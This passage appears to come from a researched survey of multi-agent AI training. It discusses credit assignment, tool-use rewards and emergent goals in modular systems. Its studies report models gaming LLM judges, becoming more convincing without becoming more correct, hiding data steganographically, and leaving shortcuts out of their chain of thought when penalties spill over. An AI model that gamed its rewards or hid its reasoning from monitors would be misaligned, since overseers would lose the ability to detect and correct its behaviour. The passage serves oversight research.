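The training also transferred to larger teams, up to a point. In the number task, teams of twelve copies trained on the shared reward still clearly outperformed the alternatives, but every method struggled with sixteen, partly because small failure rates build up. If each message has a 95% chance of reaching a copy and being recorded correctly, that copy collects all the numbers 86% of the time in a team of four (0.95³) but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen (0.95¹⁵). Jha and colleagues used models with at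 most 1.7 billion weights and trained each version once, so the results may not hold for large systems.

### Sharing out the credit for an answer

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and trained subagents in a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The orchestrator and subagents share weights, and the only reward is for a correct final answer.

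Giving both roles the same reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the system makes four attempts at a question and only one is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below it. Training then reinforces every report in the successful attempt, including a misleading one that the orchestrator ignored, and discourages every report in the failed attempts, including accurate ones.

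The researchers' method, LEAD-RL, uses a separate model to label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report receives no blame when the attempt fails, and a harmful one receives no credit when the attempt succeeds. Neutral reports receive the usual share of both. The labels can therefore block part of the reward but never add to it. The orchestrator always receives the full credit or blame.

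The table compares versions of one model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions. All three kinds of reinforcement learning started from the model in the first row, which had already learned from examples.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.50 | 12.89 | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.39 | 11.21 | 422 |
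| Both roles, shared credit | 71.00 | 13.84 | 323 |
| Both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.49 | 9.87 | 244 |

Training on the final answer did not improve accuracy with frozen subagents or with shared credit. LEAD-RL did best, but with this many questions a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. Its effect on speed is much clearer. It needed about a quarter fewer critical steps than training with shared credit, even though the reward did not include speed. The researchers suggest that better reports reduced the need for follow-up searches, but they did not test this.

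The fall in harmful reports is weaker evidence, because the same model labelled reports during training and counted the harmful ones. A subagent could learn to write reports that merely look helpful to that model. This would only help the subagent escape blame, since a helpful label brings no reward when the team fails.

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Delegation did not help the original model, which scored 58.0% with subagents and 59.0% without them. Learning from examples raised the score with subagents to 72.5%, and LEAD-RL added only one more point. After all the training, the model scored 7 points higher with subagents (73.5%) than without them (66.5%).

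Moonshot may still have been right to freeze its subagents. Wu and colleagues point out that training only the orchestrator can cause a mismatch if the updated model later plays both roles, as it does in their system. A developer who kept the old model as the subagent would avoid this. Moonshot's concern about instability also has some support, because ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

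### When one agent is enough

An orchestrator may be right to work alone. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this with OpenAI's Codex, which can delegate programming work to subagents. Without doing any training, they asked it to build whole programs and scored the results on hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, allowing subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

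Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because they led to more checking. On a task to rebuild a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the tests, while with subagents it reached 77%. When the researchers told the single agent to examine the original tool's behaviour before starting, it reached 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

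Whether serial collapse is a failure therefore depends on the task and the model. A bonus for starting subagents makes sense only if delegation is worth learning, which may stop being true as single agents improve.

### Too many tool calls, or none

Developers often reward subagents for intermediate steps, such as calling a search engine or a calculator. According to Zhang's survey, rewarding successful tool calls encourages redundant ones. The clearest measurements of this effect come from models working alone, but a developer could reward subagents the same way.

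*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model using chemistry tools was rewarded for making all the necessary calls, with no penalty for extra ones. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the trained model made 18.33, about half of them repeats. It made 98% of the necessary calls, yet in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without giving an answer. When the reward also depended on how many calls were necessary, the model made almost exactly the right number and always finished.

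A reward can also discourage tool use. The tool-use reward in *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, initially gave full marks when the model used no tools, and the model learned never to use any. The developers changed the score to zero for no calls and full marks for one, with lower marks for further calls. This stopped the model from avoiding tools, but the new score treats every question as needing one.

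Tying the reward for tool use to the final result can work better. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model that judges long answers and can search for evidence. When the model earned a reward for good tool choices even if its verdict was wrong, it searched too much. Without a tool reward, it searched too little and its accuracy fell. It did well when it earned the tool reward only for correct verdicts.

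Rewarding only the final answer does not specify how often a model should use tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that this reward does not penalize needless calls when the answer is right. The paper adds a penalty for each call that a second model classifies as unnecessary, such as a web search for a maths problem. But in *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, tool use fell almost to zero under standard training while accuracy improved. A bonus for using tools quickly increased tool use again, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is neglecting its job.

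### Writing for the judge

Many systems use a language model as a judge to reward work that a program can't check. Zhang warns in a survey that a model may then pad its messages to earn more credit. In *Debate as Reward*, which the survey cites, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. The judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and awarded 1 point for a match.

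The trained model produced ideas that were vague, overlong, or full of irrelevant detail. It also scored with ideas that contained only a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", where the proposal should have been. The judge had the question and the real abstract, so while reasoning about the match it filled in the missing idea, compared that idea with the abstract, and awarded the point. One module clearly gamed another here, since the trained model was rewarded for the judge's work.

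Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two analysts who debate each idea and an evaluator who decides. They tested both systems on 177 expert-labelled examples. With the single judge, 85% of the ideas that received the point deserved it, and with the final system, all of them did. But the researchers had also used these examples to choose among their designs, which may partly explain the perfect score. A fixed set of examples also can't include tricks that a model has yet to discover.

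This is evidence of padding in answers to a judge, not in messages between working agents, which may not be rewarded separately. In Jha and colleagues' number task, extra text slightly lowered the team's reward, and each copy ended up sending its number about once.

### Wrong answers that pass

Zhang's survey also warns of "verifier collusion", in which a model and a judge from the same family drift together until the judge's scores mean little. The survey mainly cites tests of how well models judge, not measurements of this drift. A measurement in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) suggests that the scores can come to mean little even if the judge does not drift.

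Zhou had a model with 4 billion weights answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then favoured the answers the model had accepted. A separate program checked every answer against the true solution but had no effect on training. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou gave the new answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. In a smaller sample, this copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so the answers had become more convincing. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training. Even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted 55%, up from 44%. When Zhou rewarded the model for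 matching the true solutions instead, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

The experiment deliberately used a format that left the model little room to work through each problem, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks that a model usually gets wrong. In a test where the model could reason step by step, 84% of its answers were correct at the start, and the gap was only 9 percentage points.

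*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the judge along with the model is not a complete solution, because without outside evidence the two can settle on the same shortcuts. Zhou found it more effective to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped, apparently because the answer it was judging influenced its calculation.

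This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare exactly. It would not help much with research ideas, where two good proposals may have nothing in common. Another option is to show the judge a correct answer, as LEAD-RL does when it labels reports. But Salimi and colleagues' judge had a real abstract to compare against and still rewarded the placeholders.

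## Can the whole system acquire goals that no module was given?

The model that wrote placeholders instead of research ideas exploited a loophole, but it still raised a reward that its developers had chosen. An emergent goal would be stranger, because no module would have earned a reward for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of groups of AI agents, treats emergent goals separately from emergent capabilities, since a group can acquire a new goal whether or not it can achieve it.

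### Parts that work at cross purposes

In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described how an agent's parts might work against each other. They imagine an agent with two parts. One aims for accurate beliefs, and the other chooses actions and uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the believing part, it can score better by corrupting the beliefs than by improving the world. A policy that exploits errors in a world model is a simple version of this.

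Demski and Garrabrant mention only briefly that an overly strong believing part might also be dangerous. Garrabrant explained how when a reader asked in the essay's comments. The believing part could make its beliefs slightly less accurate to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It could then use that control to make the world more predictable, for example by destroying whatever is hard to predict. Garrabrant called this "pretty unrealistic". He thought an agent was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction than to pursue exactly what its programmers had specified for one part.

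Few engineers would deliberately build an agent whose parts work against each other, but the essay gives reasons it might happen anyway. An agent that builds houses may need a part that builds stairs. If that part's only goal is stairs, it may make the house worse for their sake. If its goal is to build a good house, it is a second house-builder, and the agent's problem is no smaller than before.

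Parts with their own goals may also appear without anyone designing them. Training searches for a program that scores well, and the program it finds may itself be optimising something. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to agree with the developers' objective in the cases that training checks. Demski and Garrabrant give evolution as a real-life example, since it selected organisms for reproducing and produced people who want many other things.

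Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the argument seems to assume that the parts have long-term goals. A part could instead have limited time, a limited set of actions, or permission to use only normal strategies. When he writes a blog post, for example, he aims only to write a good post, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as far as possible. He also pointed out that the believing part could detect deception more easily if it could observe the agent's actions.

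Nobody replied to Shah in the thread. The essay offers a partial answer, that developers can put limits on the parts they design but may not know about parts that training produces. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that many parts have outputs too narrow to do much harm. One of his own models only chose which items to show a user, and he thought little could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it.

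### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) bears on both of these suggestions. It tests whether learners that can change their own future inputs will do so even when training rewards only the present step (γ = 0).

In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

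| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, so a short-sighted agent should defect every time. But cooperating raises the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while an agent that always defects averages −0.5.

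With ordinary training, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the settings that control learning. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

The reason is that the outer loop compares whole agents, not single actions. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p has an average reward of

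p − p/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2

The first p is the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step, and p/2 is the reward lost by cooperating now. The average rises with p, so the outer loop tends to copy cooperative agents, even though cooperating lowers the reward for that step.

A second test resembles Garrabrant's scenario of a part that makes the world more predictable. The learner guesses two random numbers that each average 0. If it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 on the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes all the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary training led the learner to guess the averages, while population-based training often led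 to guesses that changed the next round.

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. In both tests, this reduced the behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training. But with ten agents and an outer-loop update after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

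Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Its recommender chose which type of article to put at the top of the page, a narrow output of the kind nostalgebraist thought harmless. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. Context swapping did not work well here. The researchers had programmed the simulated readers to respond to what they saw, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can strengthen such effects but doesn't show how strong they are in real readers.

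These results come close to showing an emergent goal. The inner training discouraged cooperation, but the system as a whole selected for it, and mostly stopped doing so when context swapping removed the benefit. However, each agent in the prisoner's dilemma was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it could not have represented a goal about the future. The outer loop also favoured agents with higher rewards, which cooperation produced, so it reintroduced the incentive that the researchers had removed from the inner learner.

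The behaviour can appear even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, an ordinary Q-learning agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating (reward 0) and defected after defecting (reward −0.5). This made cooperation look about as good as defection. A biased estimate caused this, so it is not evidence of a goal, but it shows that a short time horizon is less reliable as a limit than it seems.

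### Maps with photographs hidden inside

Modules can also reach an unintended solution by cooperating. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system with two image translators. The first turned aerial photographs into maps, and the second turned maps into aerial photographs. Separate networks judged whether the results looked real. Both translators also shared a loss that measured how well an image survived a round trip from one form to the other and back:

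round-trip loss = difference between the original photograph and its reconstruction + difference between the original map and its reconstruction

CycleGAN's developers hoped this loss would make the translators preserve the meaning of each image. But a map does not normally contain enough information to reconstruct a photograph, since many photographs, with different trees and roof colours, match the same map.

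After training on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, the system reconstructed details that seemed to be missing from its maps. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots appeared solid grey on the map, but the reconstructed photograph had every dot in place. The first translator had hidden the information in tiny variations in the map's colours, and the second had learned to read them.

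To test this explanation, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, did nearly as much damage to the reconstructions as stronger noise. Ordinary JPEG compression of the maps also destroyed the reconstructions. In another test, the researchers edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second translator drew both trees.

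The second translator became more sensitive to small signals during training, so both modules had adapted to the code. Neither gained at the other's expense. The shared loss directly rewarded accurate reconstruction, and the hidden code was a way to achieve it, so this was gaming rather than an emergent goal.

A further experiment could check whether the code was only a means to an end. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the maps an extra channel in which the first translator could store information openly. If the translator then stopped altering the visible colours, there would be no reason to think the system had a separate tendency to hide things. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a method that uses CycleGAN's reversible translations to hide data on purpose.

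### An actor and a critic that learned different goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a mismatch between two modules of one agent. The actor chose the agent's actions, and the critic estimated future reward and helped train the actor. The two modules shared the layers that processed the image.

The agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. The problem became much less common when the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels.

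Across 950 images from different parts of the game, with and without a coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no clear difference. The critic seemed to have learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

The researchers then let the character pass through the wall. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. An actor that had learned the critic's preference would have stopped there or come back. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

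Moving the coin is like moving the furniture in the delivery robot's lobby. The agent kept running right even when this reduced its reward, so it appears to be pursuing a goal. But the goal does not seem to come from the combination of modules. After training, the actor alone chooses the actions, and during training it was rewarded only at the right-hand end. The experiment shows that a module can learn a different goal from the intended one, which could also happen in an agent with a single module. Langosco and colleagues say it does not demonstrate mesa-optimization either.

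The mismatch still matters when repairing such an agent, because correcting the critic might not correct the actor. Improving the wrong module could even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a biased model of reward. Improving only the world model would make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Later papers propose remedies that address the goal itself. *CoinRun* (2023) has the agent learn several hypotheses about what its reward is for, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model.

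### When two modules act as one agent

In the simplest actor-critic design, the critic minimises the error in its predictions of reward, and the actor maximises the reward that the critic predicts. When both work properly, the pair maximises the real reward, although neither module does so alone. If one action earns 3 and another earns 5, an accurate critic predicts those numbers and the actor picks the second action.

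Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain why analysing each module separately can miss a goal of the whole system. An earlier method reads an agent's incentives from a diagram of causes and effects. Applied to the actor and the critic separately, it suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, although the pair must do so to earn reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that replacing the two modules in the diagram with a single reward-maximising agent still gives correct predictions of what happens when someone changes how the system or its environment works.

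Reward is thus an emergent goal of the pair, though its designers intended it. The proof assumes that the critic predicts accurately and the actor responds with the best action. In CoinRun, both assumptions failed once the level changed, and treating the pair as a single agent pursuing coins would have led to the wrong prediction.

Jørgensen and colleagues also found that a group of modules does not count as an agent if each module's policy would stay the same however the rest of the world worked, and if the simplified description keeps everything the modules can observe. The only exception is trivial, since any system can count as an agent with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally.

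A group of frozen language models might still pursue a goal in the everyday sense, even if the theorem does not count the group as an agent under this condition. A frozen model can read about a change in its situation and act differently while following the same policy.

### Services or agents?

Researchers have long disputed whether combinations of modules tend to become agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that they need not. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would design chips or translate documents, and others would develop better services. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. He also pointed out that even a collection of rational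 agents need not act as if it were maximising a single goal, because there is no standard way to combine their goals into one. The impossibility theorem for arbiters supports this point.

Critics think competition will push developers towards agents anyway. Three years earlier, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* had argued that a system that can act, gather its own data and decide what to compute next should outperform one that only answers questions, so people will have a reason to build it. Long projects also need a program to connect the services, choose the next task, notice failures and try again. A program that does this well behaves much like an agent.

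Moonshot's agent swarm fits parts of both accounts. Its subagents are bounded services, but its orchestrator combines them into a system that pursues an overall result. But Moonshot built this agent deliberately and chose its goal, so the critics could be right that useful combinations become agents even if those agents rarely acquire emergent goals. Jørgensen and colleagues cite Drexler's report for the more worrying possibility that simpler systems might form a "super-agent" by accident.

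### Agents made of agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks the dispute needs better mathematics. He uses the term hierarchical agency for agents made of other agents, such as a company and its departments. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a group as an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does. A hierarchy exists when the same is true of the group's members.

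In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit requires a theory to describe agents at every level with the same kind of mathematical object, to be rich enough for real situations, and to represent intentions. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract is not an agent.

He suggests that a single AI model might also consist of "smaller AIs", perhaps one that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. If so, knowing each part's aim should help predict what the model does when the aims conflict. The balance between the aims might also shift if the model prepares data for its own further training. Without the mathematics, though, he does not say which aim would win. One reader objected that even a human mind is poorly described as several agents, and expected the components of the first human-level AI systems to have little agency of their own.

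Jørgensen and colleagues' framework partly meets Kulveit's requirements, and they tried a version of his test in a simulation. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as a single agent. They compared the model's total error across the five countries with the total error from assuming that pollution would not change.

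| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. Under this method and the median vote, each country behaved much like a single agent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided everything, the single-agent model's predictions were worse than assuming no change. Some of that error was unavoidable because no model can predict a random choice. The simulation contained no AI modules and the researchers present it as a proof of concept, but it suggests that whether a group acts as one agent depends heavily on its arbiter.

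### Coalitions that every member would join

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes agents as coalitions. In his earlier post *Coalitional agency*, he considers why an intelligent AI might not end up with one simple, unified goal. One reason he discusses is that agents usually benefit from protecting the goals they already have, so an AI with several goals might remain a compromise between them.

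Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, made part of this idea precise. They represent each subagent as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and treat a high probability as a preference. To combine the subagents, they multiply their probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to a power that reflects that subagent's weight:

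P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

The weights β sum to 1, and Z makes the final probabilities also sum to 1. Neural networks combine their parts this way when they add scores for each outcome before converting the totals to probabilities. A subagent benefits from joining the coalition if the logarithm of the probability it assigns to an outcome is higher on average when outcomes follow the coalition's probabilities than when they follow its own.

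Suppose two subagents with equal weights both give outcome A a probability of 90%:

| Outcome | First subagent | Second subagent | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| B | 8% | 2% | 4.1% |
| C | 2% | 8% | 4.1% |

Each subagent's score rises from −0.375 to −0.360 because the coalition makes their shared favourite more likely, which outweighs the loss on B or C. Lee and colleagues proved that coalitions in which everyone gains are possible whenever there are at least three outcomes. They are impossible with only two. For example, if one subagent gives A 90% and the other gives it 60%, the coalition gives it about 79%, so the first subagent loses.

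Coalitions of this kind are also impossible if the combined agent takes a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen subagent decide. Random dictators therefore do badly by two standards, since they also made the simulated countries hard to describe as single agents.

These theorems identify which coalitions could satisfy all their members, but not whether training produces them. They also depend on treating a network's probabilities as its preferences. A subagent in this theory scores better when the outcomes it already expects become more certain, much like Garrabrant's believing part, but a real module may have no such tendency.

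The theory makes one prediction that developers could test. Some researchers suspect that training a language model to play a helpful character also strengthens an opposite, harmful one, and they call the pair Luigi and Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters. Lee and colleagues proved that, in their model, bringing out the harmful character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the helpful one alone, at least for small changes. Developers could train two copies of a language model, one by each method, and compare how often they misbehave. If bringing out and suppressing the harmful character worked better, that would support the prediction. It would not show that the model contains subagents, because examples of bad behaviour might teach any model more clearly what to avoid.

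## Can separate rewards make a system easier to oversee?

Developers must notice an unwanted goal before they can correct it, whether it came from one module or the whole system. With a language model, they can read the chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

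The reasoning is informative because models often write down what they are about to do, even when their developers would disapprove. Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and mentions this in its reasoning. If developers penalise the mention, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI showed in 2025 that such training can produce unmentioned cheating, and proposed penalising only a model's outputs.

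This proposal treats the reasoning and the answer as two modules with separate rewards. Separate rewards caused trouble in the delivery robot, but here developers want the two modules to have different incentives. If the reasoning is never rewarded for looking good, training creates no incentive for it to be less candid.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) showed that leaving the reasoning out of the penalty calculation is not enough. Drori and colleagues call the problem feedback spillover, in which a reward or penalty meant for one part of a system changes the behaviour of another. It can happen in two ways.

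One way training on a model's answers can change its reasoning is through shared weights. The same network writes both, so a training step that makes the answers look safer may make all its text look safer, including the reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover.

Conditional spillover happens because later text depends on earlier text. Suppose a model uses a hint to answer a question, and loses 1 point whenever its answer mentions the hint. Its answer mentions the hint 80% of the time when its reasoning does, and 20% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. The model therefore loses an average of 0.8 points when its reasoning mentions the hint and 0.2 points otherwise. Training favours reasoning that leaves out the hint, even though the penalty depends only on the answer.

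Both kinds of spillover appear in the formula for a basic training method called REINFORCE. Let T be the reward for the task and P the penalty on the answer, which is zero or negative. Leaving out the size of the training step,

change in weights = T × g(reasoning) + P × g(reasoning) + T × g(answer) + P × g(answer)

Here g(reasoning) is the gradient of the log-probability of the reasoning, and g(answer) is the same for the answer, given the reasoning. Each gradient points towards weights that make its text more likely, so multiplying it by a positive number reinforces the text and multiplying it by a negative number discourages it.

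The second term causes conditional spillover because it applies the answer's penalty to the reasoning. The fourth term is meant to change only the answer, but it causes parametric spillover when the reasoning uses the same weights. Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each. For parametric spillover, Mind & Face uses two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that reads it and writes the answer. For conditional spillover, reward targeting keeps one model but drops the second term.

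| Term | Mind & Face | Reward targeting |
|---|---|---|
| T × g(reasoning) | Changes the mind | Changes the shared weights |
| P × g(reasoning) | Changes the mind | Dropped |
| T × g(answer) | Changes the face | Changes the shared weights |
| P × g(answer) | Changes the face | Changes the shared weights |

Penalising the face without changing the mind requires both separate weights and separate feedback. Mind & Face alone still lets the penalty train the mind to write reasoning that leads to unpenalised answers. If reward targeting is used alone, the penalty still changes weights that the reasoning uses. With both remedies, the penalty changes only the face, and the mind learns from the task reward.

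### Three tests of the remedies

Drori and colleagues trained small language models on three tasks, with and without a penalty on the output. They measured how often the reasoning contained what the penalty targeted, but never trained on that measurement. Each result is an average over ten runs.

In the first task, a model with 8 billion weights had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had replaced the correct answer with a random one stored in the program, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the stored answer. One version of the penalty applied when the output contained the word "verifier". Another used a language model to judge whether the output mentioned reading the program's code.

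With either penalty, the model nearly always submitted the stored answer, but its reasoning less often mentioned reading it. The penalty that used a judge is better evidence of concealment, because a model that learns to avoid one word may still describe the same action in other words. Combining Mind & Face with reward targeting removed the spillover entirely, while the training reward stayed high.

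In the second task, the researchers gave a model with 4 billion weights a question and a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. They chose the correct answer at random and put it in the hint, so the model had to use the hint to do well. When they penalised answers that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning.

On this task, each remedy alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the training reward. Together they kept the hint about as visible as in training without a penalty, but the reward ended up close to zero. That reward combines success at the task with the penalty, so a low value could mean wrong answers, penalised answers or both. Either way, the training largely failed to achieve its purpose. The remedies were better than ordinary training for both monitoring and performance on only two of the three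 tasks, although the paper's abstract describes them as better for both.

In the third task, a model with 14 billion weights had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. It could write out the full derivative and then factor it, or use the product rule, which avoids writing it out. Before training, the model did not use the product rule even when the researchers showed it examples. After they penalised answers containing the full derivative, the derivative disappeared from the reasoning as well. Using both remedies brought most of it back into the reasoning without lowering the training reward.

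Drori and colleagues concede that this third result does not show concealment. The penalty targeted the written derivative, and the model did stop writing it. The result is still evidence of spillover, because a penalty on the answer changed how the model reasoned.

These tests don't show how strong spillover is in larger models, which may distinguish more sharply between reasoning and answers. The results also concern reasoning that the models could leave out and still succeed, so they don't contradict earlier findings that concealment seems not to happen when a model needs to write down its reasoning to complete the task.

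Longer training may make the effect stronger. In an earlier version of the puzzle experiment, with a smaller model, the success rate was 93.8% without a penalty and 82.6% with a judge's penalty after 10,000 attempts. In a single run of 40,000 attempts, success was 87%, and the judge rarely found mentions of the code in the reasoning by then. The model could therefore succeed more often while revealing less.

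### What separation costs

Reward targeting adds almost no computation, since it only drops a term from a formula. Mind & Face keeps two models in memory, and the face must process everything the mind has written before starting its answer. Generating text takes at most twice the computation, because the simplest approach runs both models at every step and uses the output of whichever is needed. In the puzzle task with the judge's penalty, training took 30% longer with two models of the same size and no optimization for speed. A smaller face might reduce this overhead, since presenting an answer is usually easier than finding it.

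The loss of reward on the hint task is a more serious drawback than the extra computing time. A developer may have to accept either fewer correct answers or more answers that incur the penalty. By contrast, separation sped up training in the robot models whose developers blocked the action expert's gradient.

Even with separate rewards, the face is still rewarded for making its answer look good, and not for matching the mind's reasoning. Someone who reads only the answer may therefore learn no more than before. Overseers benefit only if they read the reasoning, and even that may be incomplete. The task reward trains the mind to write whatever helps the face succeed, which need not include everything an overseer would want to know.

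### When the reward sees the reasoning by accident

Developers can also accidentally expose a model's reasoning to a reward directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened with a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

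Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of the evidence from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If those signs tracked the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the figures were roughly these:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
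| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a drop of about 10%, while the total number of shortcuts rose by a quarter. In a comparable run where the reward had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment.

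Anthropic made a similar mistake when training Claude models that people use. Its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping things out of its reasoning.

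When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model performed just as well. So on those problems it was not relying on information hidden in its exact wording, unlike the image translators, which relied on tiny variations in their maps' colours. But a paraphrase test can't detect whether the reasoning leaves something out.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes two other incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood reports that a separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much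 on the reasoning, and praises the company for disclosing the errors.

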